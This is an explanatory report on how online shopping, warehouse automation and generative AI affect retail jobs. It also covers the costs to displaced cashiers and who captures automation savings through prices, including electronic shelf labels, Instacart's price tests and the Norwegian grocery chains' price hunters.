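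For a cashier with average earnings, a 2.4 per cent loss would be about $470 a year. Hourly workers, especially part-timers, had large losses, as one would expect if shops responded to lower sales by giving out fewer shifts.

The effect of online shopping could be larger than this estimate, because customers hundreds of miles from a fulfilment centre can also order online, so shops in the comparison counties were probably losing sales too. However, online retailers choose where to build, and the counties they choose may differ from others in ways that also affect shops.

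Machine learning can account for only part of this loss. Amazon and Otto need forecasting software to manage millions of products, and recommendations help customers find them. But people also shop online for low prices, wide choice and fast delivery. Chava and colleagues measured the effect of the whole business, and nobody seems to have worked out how much of that effect comes from the software.

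### Do warehouses replace the jobs?

Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argued in 2017 that online retail had created more jobs than it destroyed. In *How Ecommerce Creates Jobs and Reduces Income Inequality*, he calculated that fulfilment centres and online retailers had added 400,000 jobs since the end of 2007, while physical shops had lost 140,000. He also found that fulfilment centres paid 31 per cent more than shops in the same area.

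Mandel's comparison only counts jobs, so it is weaker evidence than Chava and colleagues'. Physical shops might have grown without online competition, in which case they lost more than 140,000 potential jobs. In *Unfulfilled Promises*, a 2018 Economic Policy Institute report, Janelle Jones and Ben Zipperer compared counties before and after Amazon opened a fulfilment centre. Warehouse employment rose by about 30 per cent, but total private employment did not clearly rise. The new warehouse jobs may have replaced others in the same county or been too few to affect the total.

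Warehousing and storage employed 1.84 million Americans in October 2026, and couriers and messengers employed another 1.11 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Together they employed less than a fifth as many people as retail, and many of these people move goods for factories or offices. Warehousing has also stopped growing, with almost the same number of jobs in October 2026 as a year earlier.

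Warehouse work tends to pay better than shop work. Amazon said in September 2025 that its American warehouse and delivery staff would earn more than $23 an hour on average, while the median retail cashier earns $15.90. More of the warehouse jobs are full time, which widens the gap in weekly income. But large warehouses cluster near motorways and big cities, while shops are more widely spread. A warehouse job 40 miles away is little use to a cashier who has no car or can only work while her children are at school.

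### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

Warehouse jobs are becoming easier to automate. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, when it employed about 1.5 million people. Most of the robots carry shelves or parcels, while newer ones use machine learning to recognise, grasp and sort objects of different shapes.

In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027. That would save about 30 cents on each item it picked, packed and delivered. By 2033, executives hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people while selling twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

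Amazon plans to need 600,000 fewer workers than it would if it doubled its sales using its existing methods, which doesn't mean it will dismiss 600,000 people. Still, the figure is about three times the number of jobs the bureau expects all of transportation and warehousing to add by 2035 (around 200,000, or growth of 3.1 per cent). If Amazon achieves even half of its plan, and competitors copy it, warehouses will probably hire far fewer former shop workers than they did in the 2010s.

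Recent monthly figures don't show whether machine learning has reduced retail employment overall. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that transportation and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs in November and retail lost 6,000. Such small changes are easy to overinterpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its first estimate of October retail employment by about 20,000, more than three times November's loss.

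### Young workers and generative AI

Research on recent AI mainly covers office jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The exposed jobs included software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly, and pay had changed little.

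Critics replied that much of the fall began before many companies were using the tools. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies stopped hiring after a pandemic boom, both of which would have hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to account for this by comparing more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm, and they found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies. That makes interest rates a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule them out, because a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring junior analysts before receptionists.

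Studies of the whole workforce have found less evidence of an effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. Broady and colleagues found that employment in the occupations best suited to Copilot grew by 4 per cent between 2019 and 2024, although it dipped slightly in the final year.

In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a similar conclusion for Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time but had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours. The data rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent.

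The main objection to the Danish research is that its records end in 2024, when most people used chatbots for advice or drafting and few companies had AI agents that could complete a task alone. An average across workers can also hide losses among beginners, especially young applicants whom firms no longer hire.

Neither research team studied cashiers or shelf stockers as an exposed group. The closest match in retail is its customer service staff, who number about 412,000. If 24 per cent of them are under 25, as in the occupation as a whole, and employment in that age group fell by 13 per cent, retail would lose about 13,000 jobs. That is less than 0.1 per cent of retail employment, too small a loss to notice in the sector's total.

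*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, 2025) found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer people. The drop in junior hiring was especially steep in wholesale and retail. The study used résumés and job advertisements, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. But people who publish detailed résumés online are more likely to work in a retailer's head office than at its tills, and firms that recruit AI specialists may also have been reorganising in other ways.

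### Why a finding that AI protects retail jobs is unreliable

By contrast, *The Impact of AI Adoption on Retail Across Countries and Industries* (Liu, 2025) finds that retail has lower job losses where more AI is in use, and concludes that AI strengthens existing retail jobs. The paper uses 200 observations from five countries and ten industries between 2020 and 2025.

The data are not believable. They come from a file on Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload a dataset, and show an average "job loss rate" of 21.9 per cent for retail. If that were an annual rate, fewer than a quarter of retail jobs would be left after six years. The average for health care is 25.6 per cent, although hospitals in the countries covered plainly did not lose a quarter of their staff. Australia's rate across industries supposedly rises from 6.6 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025. The file also lists average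 AI adoption in retail as 48 per cent, while the American census survey found that only 14 per cent of retail firms were using AI in 2026.

The statistics also have problems. Across all industries, Liu finds no relationship between AI and job losses. Liu then tests each of the ten industries separately and picks out the two that came closest to statistical significance, retail and marketing. Retail's result had a p-value of 0.061, so a result at least this strong would appear about 6 per cent of the time if AI had no effect. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one such result would be about 47 per cent.

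A design flaw undermines a further calculation in which retail's result is apparently significant. The calculation lets the effect of AI differ in retail and marketing, but doesn't let average job losses in those two industries differ from those in the other eight. Both averages are lower, so the estimates of AI's effect wrongly include part of that difference. For example, more AI goes with higher job losses when Liu examines marketing alone, but the extra effect for marketing is negative in the combined calculation.

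### Walmart's plan to grow without adding staff

Walmart is the largest private employer in the United States. In September 2025, Doug McMillon, then its chief executive, said that AI would change "literally every job". Walmart expected to keep its workforce at about 2.1 million people over the next three years while its sales grew.

Suppose Walmart's sales grow by 4 per cent a year, or 12.5 per cent over three years. If staff numbers would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the plan would avoid adding about 260,000 jobs. But part of any increase in sales comes from higher prices, which create no extra work. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, Walmart will handle only about 3 per cent more goods after three years, and the plan would avoid adding only around 62,000 jobs.

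Even those 62,000 jobs would not all be due to AI. Retail productivity has grown by about 3 per cent a year for decades, which would be more than enough to handle the extra goods. Walmart also has a long record of growing without adding staff, and that policy did not begin with AI. It had about 2.2 million employees in early 2015 and 2.1 million ten years later, while its annual sales rose from $486 billion to $681 billion. Inflation accounts for most of that increase, though, and the sale of foreign businesses such as the British supermarket Asda removed many employees from the count.

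By July 2026, Walmart was more cautious about the technology, saying it seemed "too early to make predictions on the impact" of AI (Walmart, 2026). It reported a workforce of 2.1 million, including 1.6 million in the United States. It also said it had moved staff into 100,000 "in-demand" jobs ahead of schedule, more than half of them through promotion. These moves may benefit the workers, but a promotion doesn't increase total employment because it fills one job and leaves another empty.

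Layoff counts don't include any jobs that Walmart avoids creating. Because turnover is high, Walmart could even replace departing cashiers with delivery staff and keep its total headcount at 2.1 million. To estimate the job loss, researchers would have to compare Walmart's hiring with that of a similar company that did not use AI, and no other company is quite like Walmart.

### Pandemic losses, interest rates and a shrinking workforce

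Retail employment began to fall before the pandemic. It peaked in January 2017 and had dropped by 248,000 by the end of 2019, according to the bureau (2021). On the annual measure, shops lost nearly 800,000 jobs between 2019 and 2020 but had regained all of them by 2023, so the pandemic alone can't explain why employment was lower in 2025.

Retail employment has fallen by about 239,000 jobs, or 1.5 per cent, since 2023. Retailers began using language models in this period, but borrowing was also expensive. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

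In the year to October 2026, sellers of building materials and garden equipment lost 22,000 jobs, and sellers of furniture, electronics and appliances lost 15,000. Interest rates are a likely cause, because people often buy these things when they move house or can borrow cheaply. General merchandise retailers, the group that includes Walmart and Target, added 53,000 jobs. If AI were the main reason for job losses, one would expect to see them at these large chains, which have the most money to spend on AI.

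This explanation fits supermarkets and other food shops less well. They lost about 23,000 jobs in the same year, although people buy food whatever the interest rate. Self-checkout or electronic labels could have contributed, as could competition from general merchandise chains that sell groceries.

A shortage of workers may also hold employment down. The American labour force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026, and unemployment was only 4.0 per cent. A store that can't fill a vacancy may buy a machine instead, so its staff shrinks as its use of technology grows, even though no worker lost a job to the machine.

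### Payroll costs and head-office cuts in Britain

British retailers had an obvious reason to cut jobs in 2025. That April, the government raised employers' national insurance, a payroll tax, from 13.8 to 15 per cent. It also lowered the annual pay at which the tax starts from £9,100 to £5,000, and raised the main minimum wage from £11.44 to £12.21 an hour.

The annual cost of pay and tax for a part-timer who works 16 hours a week on that wage rose by 14 per cent, from about £9,580 to £10,930, compared with 10 per cent for someone who works 37.5 hours. Many chains could have cut part-time jobs after this even without AI, although higher labour costs also make automation more attractive.

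Yet the largest cuts seem to have been in head offices. Retail Times' *Retail role demand falls by 12% as businesses reshape workforces* (2026) describes the consultancy Q5's analysis of more than 160 British retail and consumer businesses, where demand for retail roles had fallen by 12 per cent since 2023. Demand fell by 25 per cent for central customer and digital roles and by 20 per cent for finance roles, while jobs in shops were largely protected.

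The tax and wage increases raised the cost of low-paid shop staff most, so they don't directly explain why head offices shrank more. One possible reason is software that automates routine office work. Another is that chains cut office jobs to pay for the rising cost of essential shop staff. Q5 cites employment costs, weak consumer confidence and AI, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It also advises companies on reorganising, so it has an interest in describing the changes as dramatic.

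### What companies say when they cut jobs

Employers rarely blame AI in official layoff notices. In 2026, they more often cited mergers, store closures and wage costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Everyone Blames AI for Retail Layoffs* (2026). For example, the American company that owns Saks Fifth Avenue and Neiman Marcus cut about 640 corporate jobs after the two department store chains merged, since a merged company needs only one finance department.

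H&M announced in February 2026 that it would lay off 181 people at a customer service centre in Chicago. Broady and colleagues note that the announcement did not give AI as the reason. Chatbots can reduce customer service jobs more easily than most other retail jobs, so AI may have played a part, but H&M could also have moved the calls to a cheaper office.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce. But after the job cuts of October 2025, he said the decision was not really driven by AI, "not right now at least", and attributed it to culture and too many layers of management.

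How a company explains job cuts depends partly on its audience. Investors may welcome cuts attributed to better technology, while staff, customers and politicians may not. New York added a question about automation to its layoff form in 2025, which makes it harder for employers to avoid the subject. But the form covers only large layoffs, not vacancies that a retailer leaves unfilled.

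## Which workers lose most when retail jobs go?

A 3 per cent fall in retail jobs over eight years is small for the industry, but it can do lasting harm to the cashiers who lose their jobs, depending on what work they find next. The best American evidence indicates that losing a low-wage job does more long-term damage than many economists assumed. They expected little damage for reasons such as the number of people retailers hire, about 690,000 a month, and how little hourly pay someone already close to the minimum wage can lose.

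### What it costs to lose a $15 job

In *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?*, Rose and Shem-Tov (2023) linked census surveys to official earnings records from 21 states. They followed about 233,000 people who worked full time between 2001 and 2008 for no more than $15 an hour in 2020 dollars. Around 15 per cent worked in retail, but the paper gives no separate result for them.

People who leave low-wage jobs tend to have earned less beforehand, so comparing leavers with stayers would exaggerate the harm from losing a job. Rose and Shem-Tov instead compared workers at firms that shrank sharply with workers at similar firms that didn't, in the same state and industry. They then scaled up the difference, because only some workers at the shrinking firms left as a result of the cuts.

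After about a year, people who had lost their jobs this way were earning 46 per cent less than they otherwise would have. After six years they were still earning 13 per cent less. Over the whole period they lost about $42,000, or 1.3 years' earnings, and other members of their households did not make up the difference.

Lower hourly pay accounted for 38 per cent of the long-run loss in earnings. The rest came from having no job, or from working fewer weeks and hours. Four to six years after the job loss, these workers were 5.8 percentage points less likely to be employed and 4.1 points more likely to be looking for work, so most had probably not chosen to work less.

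Rose and Shem-Tov think the main problem is a shortage of steady, full-time low-wage jobs. In a model they fitted to their results, a low-wage worker receives a job offer every three or four months, but nearly 70 per cent of offers pay less than $1,333 a month, about what someone earns working 22 hours a week at $15 an hour. A cashier could therefore find another job fairly quickly and still spend years trying to get her old hours back.

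The sample left out part-time workers and anyone under 22, which excludes most cashiers. The estimate could be too high for a student who loses a 15-hour job, because she has less to lose. But it could be too low for a full-time cashier replaced by a machine, because it measures losses when one firm shrinks while similar firms nearby operate as usual. If every supermarket in town closes staffed tills, the employers most likely to hire her are cutting back too.

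According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 345,000 people lost retail jobs they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, because of closures, too little work or abolished positions. In January 2026, 69.1 per cent of them had a job, slightly more than the 66.1 per cent of displaced workers across all industries. Another 16.6 per cent were unemployed and 14.3 per cent had left the labour force. Some had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey, so more will have found work since.

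### When a firm automates without a mass layoff

The American firms shrank for many reasons. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) studied automation specifically in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, using Dutch company accounts from 2000 to 2016. The accounts record what each firm paid outside specialists for automation, which includes self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. They don't show which of these a firm bought.

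Bessen and colleagues define an automation event as a year in which this spending, as a share of the firm's costs, reaches at least three times its usual level. They followed people who had worked at the firm for at least three years and compared them with similar workers at firms that had an automation event five or more years later. Because all the firms eventually automated, the comparison is less likely to reflect general differences between firms that automate and firms that don't.

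In the final version of their paper, published in 2025, Bessen and colleagues found that the average worker lost 9 per cent of one year's earnings over five years. In their 2020 draft, the loss was 10 per cent, or about €4,000, and unemployment and other benefits replaced only 15 per cent of it. People lost income mainly because they spent more days out of work. Daily pay did not clearly fall for those who had jobs.

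Most researchers define a mass layoff as a firm cutting at least 30 per cent of its staff at once, but after an automation event, workers leave gradually. In the fifth year, 12.5 per cent of the remaining workers left the automating firms, compared with 8.8 per cent in the comparison group. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier draft by Bessen and colleagues, concludes that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do.

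The Dutch figure of 9 per cent is an average over everyone at the firm, including people who kept their jobs, while the American figure of 13 per cent covers only people who lost theirs. Suppose a Dutch shop chain has 100 long-serving workers who lose an average of €4,000 each, or €400,000 in total. If ten of them left because of the automation and bore the whole loss, each would have lost €40,000, roughly a year's pay.

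The table converts the draft's yearly estimates into losses over five years.

| Group of Dutch workers | Loss over five years, as a share of one year's pay |
|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail | 20% |
| Manufacturing | 9% |
| Firms with fewer than 20 employees | 19% |
| Firms with 500 or more employees | 6% |
| Women | 14% |
| Men | 8% |
| Aged 50 or over | 15% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 7% |

None of the differences within these pairs is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so the loss in retail and wholesale may not be twice the loss in manufacturing. It is still reasonable to conclude that shop and warehouse workers also suffer losses. The study excludes full-time students and people who earned less than €5,000 a year, so it leaves out teenagers who stack shelves after school.

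Recent hires had no measurable loss. They may have found it easier to adapt, or their employers may have hired them with the new technology in mind. Bessen and colleagues tested spending on computers separately and found that it did not reduce workers' earnings either, so buying office computers evidently affects workers differently from installing self-checkouts.

### Differences by sex, age, race and education

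The main reason women in retail lose more appears to be that more of them hold the jobs that disappear, rather than that each woman finds it harder to recover. Most cashiers are women, while stock clerks are more often men. The Upjohn Institute describes research by Aaronson and Phelan, which found that when minimum wage increases made low-paid labour more expensive, employment fell in jobs made up of routine mental tasks, relative to other low-wage jobs, but not in jobs made up of routine manual tasks. Taking payment is closer to routine mental work, while filling shelves is closer to routine manual work.

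Men and women seem to lose similar proportions of their earnings after losing a job. Rose and Shem-Tov found slightly larger losses for men, and the Dutch draft found larger ones for women, but neither difference is clear. The same percentage loss still leaves women with less to live on. Among full-time retail salespeople in 2014–16, IWPR put median earnings at $38,000 for men and $26,000 for women, partly because men and women tend to sell different goods. A 13 per cent loss would leave a man with median earnings about $33,100 and a woman about $22,600.

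Older workers are less likely to be working again after losing a job. Across all industries, 72.9 per cent of long-serving workers aged 25 to 54 who lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figure for those aged 55 to 64 was 57.3 per cent. Some of the older group wanted to retire, but a larger share of them than of the younger group were unemployed. In the Netherlands, automation raised the rate of early retirement by about 18 per cent.

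Not every study finds this pattern. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks to identify workers exposed to labour-saving technology. Exposure reduced the earnings of American workers of all ages, in both manual and office jobs, including those who were well paid compared with their peers.

The evidence on race is weaker. Across all industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 60.9 per cent of displaced Black workers were back in work, compared with 66.9 per cent of white workers and 64.2 per cent of Hispanic workers. The figure for Asian workers was 85.3 per cent, but it had jumped by 22 percentage points in two years, which shows how unstable estimates for small groups can be. Rose and Shem-Tov found similar losses for white and non-white workers, but 82 per cent of their sample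 was white and the non-white estimate is imprecise.

The final Dutch study finds larger losses among workers with a middle level of schooling. One possible reason is that a department manager who can't find another manager's job may have to take one that requires no qualifications, whereas a cashier with no qualifications was already in that kind of job.

The American results on length of service are similar. Among people who had earned $15 to $30 an hour, those with at least three years at the firm were losing about $3,000 a quarter six years later, compared with $1,300 for those with a year or less. Length of service made no clear difference to the losses of workers who had earned under $15. Long-serving department managers, buyers and specialist salespeople therefore probably lose the most money when retail jobs go. Low-paid workers lose less money but are more likely to end up without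 a job.

Where displaced workers live affects their chances of finding another job, because most people look for work near home. Rose and Shem-Tov found no clear sign that displaced workers moved to another state. The share of long-serving displaced workers who were employed again in January 2026 ranged from about 60 per cent in the West North Central states, such as Minnesota and Iowa, to 73 per cent in Texas and its neighbours. Within a state, a cashier's chances also depend on whether a fulfilment centre is nearby.

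### Can a cashier move to stocking, picking or driving?

Stocking pays slightly more per hour than cashier work. At the median rates in retail, a cashier who works 25 hours a week earns about $398, and a stocker earns the same in about 23 hours. If that cashier moves to stocking but gets only 20 hours a week, her weekly pay falls by about $51.

A woman who moves from cashier to stock clerk may well get more hours. In 2014–16, 64 per cent of women stock clerks worked full time, compared with 39 per cent of women cashiers. But stocking involves heavy lifting and often night work, so a 60-year-old cashier with a bad back can't easily switch. Very little research follows individual cashiers into stocking, order picking or driving, so we don't know how many make the move or how long they stay.

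Moving into logistics doesn't guarantee security either. Among long-serving workers who lost jobs in transportation and warehousing between 2023 and 2025, 60.6 per cent had found work by January 2026, a lower share than in retail. The numbers are small, so the gap could be due to chance.

### Are shop jobs a first step to better ones?

IWPR calls retail a typical first job for many people, but that doesn't show that it leads to a better one. A student who works on a till for two years and then becomes a nurse would probably have become a nurse without the retail job.

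Rose and Shem-Tov's data allow a rough test for adults. The full sample earned about $8,600 a quarter at the start. Six years later, the workers who had escaped the job cuts averaged $8,015 after inflation, including those who had stopped working. Those still earning averaged about $9,900, 15 per cent more than the starting average, but part of that rise may reflect the lowest earners dropping out. This is slow progress for people who had worked full time throughout the year before the study began.

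For teenagers, the best evidence comes from summer jobs that New York City allocated by lottery. *The Effects of Youth Employment* (2016), by Alexander Gelber, Adam Isen and Judd Kessler, compared applicants who won a place with those who didn't. The jobs had no effect on college enrolment and slightly lowered average earnings for the next three years, though they also reduced imprisonment and deaths. The result is a reason not to assume that every early job raises later pay, but these jobs were short, subsidised and mostly outside retail, so a year in a shop might do more.

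Some people rise within retail, but women benefit less than their numbers would suggest. In 2014–16 they held 52 per cent of retail jobs but 45.5 per cent of posts supervising sales staff, up from 41.5 per cent in 2000. The number of these posts is limited, and official forecasters expect it to fall. A shop job can still be worth having because it pays the rent or fits around school, even if it doesn't lead to a better one.

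### The people who are never hired

Statistics on displaced workers, like layoff counts, leave out people who were never hired. They also miss most young workers. Only 54,000 of the 3.3 million long-serving workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 were aged 20 to 24, because few people that age have spent three years in one job. The survey does not cover teenagers.

High turnover reduces the harm to applicants. If American retailers cut 1 per cent of their jobs in a year entirely by hiring less, they would make about 155,000 fewer hires out of more than 8 million. The average applicant would barely notice, but applicants would certainly notice in a town where the main supermarket had stopped hiring.

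A fall in turnover could matter much more. If the share of workers leaving each month dropped from 4.6 to 4.1 per cent, retailers would have about 930,000 fewer vacancies a year without cutting any jobs. Better schedules or less stressful work could lower turnover, so a change that helps existing staff can make it harder for school leavers to find retail work.

These totals overstate the alternatives open to students and people who care for children or parents. A mother who is free from ten until two can work a lunchtime shift at a nearby till, but not a ten-hour shift in a warehouse. If the lunchtime shift disappears, she may stop looking for work, and she will then appear in official figures as outside the labour force instead of unemployed. The research on young workers in jobs exposed to generative AI mainly covers office work, so little of it applies to her.

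### Small shops in poorer countries

In much of Latin America, around half of all workers are informal, meaning they have no legal protection or social insurance. In Bolivia, Peru and Honduras, the share is more than two-thirds. Much of the region's retail consists of family shops and street stalls, which have no payroll to cut and provide no redundancy pay.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models an economy with formal and informal sectors and simulates a 1 per cent fall in the price of imported AI. In the simulation, if AI easily replaces formal workers, formal employers need fewer people and the informal sector absorbs some of those displaced. If AI and formal workers are more useful together, formal employment and wages rise.

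Several of these conclusions follow from what the model assumes:

- Formal employers alone use AI, and informal businesses use only labour. In reality, a shopkeeper with a phone can ask a chatbot how to price her stock.
- Workers move freely between the two sectors, and both pay the same wage. A cashier who becomes a street vendor therefore suffers no loss of pay relative to the colleagues she left behind, which is the very loss that matters here.
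- The model has no unemployment. Every hour of work is either formal or informal, so informal work has to absorb the people whom formal employers no longer need, unless they choose to work less.
- One representative household stands for everybody, so the model can't show which workers lose. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge this.

The model also assumes that countries trade formal output but not informal output. This division doesn't fit a supermarket and the corner shop opposite it, because they sell the same rice to the same customers.

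Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 per cent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, with only 2 to 5 per cent at serious risk of automation. Informal workers are less exposed than formal ones. These estimates compare job tasks with what AI can do, so they leave out indirect losses, such as when a shopkeeper loses customers to a better-run competitor.

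Evidence on that kind of loss comes from Mexico, though it predates the current technology. In *Retail Globalization and Household Welfare* (2018), David Atkin, Benjamin Faber and Marco Gonzalez-Navarro studied what happened when foreign supermarket chains opened there. The average household gained substantially, mainly because its cost of living fell, and average local employment and incomes changed little. But some domestic shops closed, the profits of others fell, and people who worked in traditional retail earned less.

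The Mexican chains brought much more than software, including cheaper supplies and larger stores. If machine learning helps such chains cut prices or keep shelves full, small shops could lose customers in the same way without using AI. The owners would have no employer to compensate them and usually no unemployment insurance. Even long-serving Dutch employees recovered only about a seventh of their losses from benefits.

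## Who gets the money that retail automation saves or earns?

When a machine takes over a cashier's work, the store stops paying her wages. Part of that money goes to the company that supplies the machine. The rest can go to customers as lower prices, to owners as profit, or to the remaining staff as higher pay, depending on how hard the store has to compete for shoppers and for workers.

### Dividing $100

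Suppose a machine saves a store $100 in wages and, as in the earlier supermarket example, costs 70 per cent of that amount. The supplier receives $70, much of which covers its own costs, and the store keeps the remaining $30.

If rivals can buy the same machine and shoppers compare prices, competition pushes prices down until customers get the whole $30. The remaining staff get nothing extra, because the store pays the going rate for their work.

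A store without close rivals can keep some of the money. If its sales fall by the same amount with each extra dollar on the price, the most profitable price is

p = (a + c) / 2,

where c is the cost of selling one more item and a is the price at which nobody would buy it. When the cost falls by $1, the price falls by 50 cents, so customers and owners get about $15 each.

Suppose this store is also the main employer in a small town. Because it needs fewer people, it can skip a raise that would have given the remaining staff $10. It then has $40 to divide between customers and owners, who get $20 each.

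| Who receives the money | Strong competition | Weak competition between shops | Weak competition plus monopsony power over workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology supplier | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Customers | $30 | $15 | $20 |
| Owners | $0 | $15 | $20 |
| Remaining workers | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

The formula covers only costs that rise with sales. If a store had to employ a night attendant no matter how little it sold, saving those wages doesn't change its most profitable price. So if the store has no close rivals, its owners keep the whole $30.

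To tell these cases apart, researchers need a store's prices, profit margin and staff pay, along with the supplier's contract, which is rarely public. Under strong competition, prices fall relative to the store's wholesale costs, and the margin soon returns to its old level. The margin stays higher if competition is weak. If the store has monopsony power, its pay would fall behind what similar workers earn in towns with more employers.

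Suppliers can take a large share of the savings for years. Electronic shelf labels cost $5 to $20 each, according to an executive quoted by Newsday, so a store with 100,000 products would pay $500,000 to $2 million. That is more than the $400,000 in the earlier payback estimate, so the store's labour savings would take even longer to cover the cost.

### Prices after electronic shelf labels

Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Sanders and Robert Bray looked for surge pricing, or temporary price increases when demand is high, at one unnamed American grocery chain. They used more than 180 million observations from 114 stores in four states, according to UC San Diego. The prices were from 2019 to 2024, and the chain began installing electronic labels in October 2022.

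Before the labels, temporary price increases affected 0.005 per cent of products on a given day. Afterwards the share rose by 0.0006 percentage points, or from 5 products a day to between 5 and 6 in a store with 100,000 products. Discounts also became slightly more common.

The chain seems to have kept its old pricing routine and stopped printing price tags. Coupons in the News (2025) reports that about 4.5 per cent of a store's prices changed on an average day, and that the electronic labels barely affected that share. This is strong evidence that the chain did not use surge pricing in its first year or two with the labels. It is weaker evidence about other chains or later years, especially since senators were already questioning Kroger about its labels in 2024.

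The research also doesn't show who received the labour savings. A search for short-lived price increases would have missed a lasting 1 per cent rise in every price. Comparing stores with and without labels might have missed it too, because the chain tended to change prices everywhere at once. For the same reason, the results can't show whether customers received a small, lasting price cut.

European shops have used the labels more actively. A British chain changed the prices of perishable products 54 per cent more often after installing them, according to Texas McCombs' *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food*. Its shops added discounts as food approached its expiry date. A chain elsewhere in the European Union combined the labels with barcodes that record expiry dates, and its price changes increased by 853 per cent.

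These discounts can benefit both the shop and its customers. If a shop sells a $4 box of blueberries for $2 instead of throwing it away, the customer saves $2 and the shop receives $2 it would have lost. But a customer who would have paid $4 may wait for the discount, so the shop's gain depends on how many people wait.

Stamatopoulos argues that surge pricing would make little sense for grocers because they need repeat customers and have trouble measuring how people respond to prices. Online sellers can measure this more easily by showing different shoppers different prices.

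### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the pricing software firm Eversight in 2022. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how volunteers tested Instacart's prices that September. Groups opened the app at the same time and chose the same 18 to 20 items from the same store. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied usable screenshots.

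Instacart showed different prices to different people for 74 per cent of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. The totals for identical baskets varied by about 7 per cent.

Groundwork Collaborative multiplied that 7 per cent by $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what a household of four spends on groceries in a year, and got about $1,200. Caron told the Senate that Instacart's practice costs families more than that. But $1,200 is roughly the yearly difference between a family that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. Instacart said it assigned customers to prices at random. If so, few families would have been at either extreme all year.

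The tests may have lowered some average prices. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62 per cent of participants saw a box of crackers at $4.89, while others saw $4.69, $4.31 or $3.99. The average was about $4.73. Instacart says that most customers see the standard price, which would be $4.89 here, but that can't be confirmed from the screenshots. If the standard price was $4.89, the test saved the average shopper 16 cents, but if it was $3.99, the test cost her 74 cents.

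The differences had no statistically significant link to the volunteers' age, race, sex or income. The tests therefore provide no evidence of surveillance pricing, although Instacart acknowledged that brands could use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts.

Random price tests let a retailer estimate how demand for each product responds to its price, then choose more profitable prices to charge all customers. Instacart advertised that Eversight could raise a shop's sales by 1 to 3 per cent and its profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5 per cent. Any lasting cost to customers would therefore come mostly from the prices a shop chooses after a test.

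Some of the money went to Instacart instead of Target. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

Instacart ended its price tests in December 2025, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart still lets shops and brands test different discounts on different customers. A shop can get much the same information as it would from a price test by setting a high regular price and varying the discount.

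### Norway's price hunters

Shops that learn each other's prices quickly can have less reason to cut their own. Norway's three big grocery groups, Norgesgruppen, Coop and Rema 1000, have about 95 per cent of the market. From 2011, each gave the others' staff wide access to its shops to record prices with hand scanners. These "price hunters" eventually reported some prices several times a day.

A price cut is less profitable the faster rivals match it. Suppose a chain sells 1,000 frozen pizzas a day at a profit of $2 each. If it cuts the price by 20 cents and rivals don't follow, it sells 1,300 and earns $340 a day more. Once rivals match the cut, its sales return to 1,000 and it earns $200 a day less than before the cut. Over a week, the cut adds $2,380 to profit if rivals never match it, but reduces profit by $860 if they match it after one day.

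The same speed makes price increases less risky for a chain. It could raise a price, see whether its rivals followed and quickly reverse the increase if they didn't, according to Norway's note for the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026). The Norwegian Competition Authority says documents that officials seized in 2018 show the chains using price information this way.

The authority fined the groups 4.9 billion kroner in 2024, and an appeals tribunal upheld the fines in August 2025. The groups then challenged the tribunal's decision in court, where the hearing began in October 2026. A verdict is expected in the first half of 2027. Olaisen and Sandøy (2026), in *Matkjedenes prisjegere i retten*, report that the groups believe their price hunters led to lower prices.

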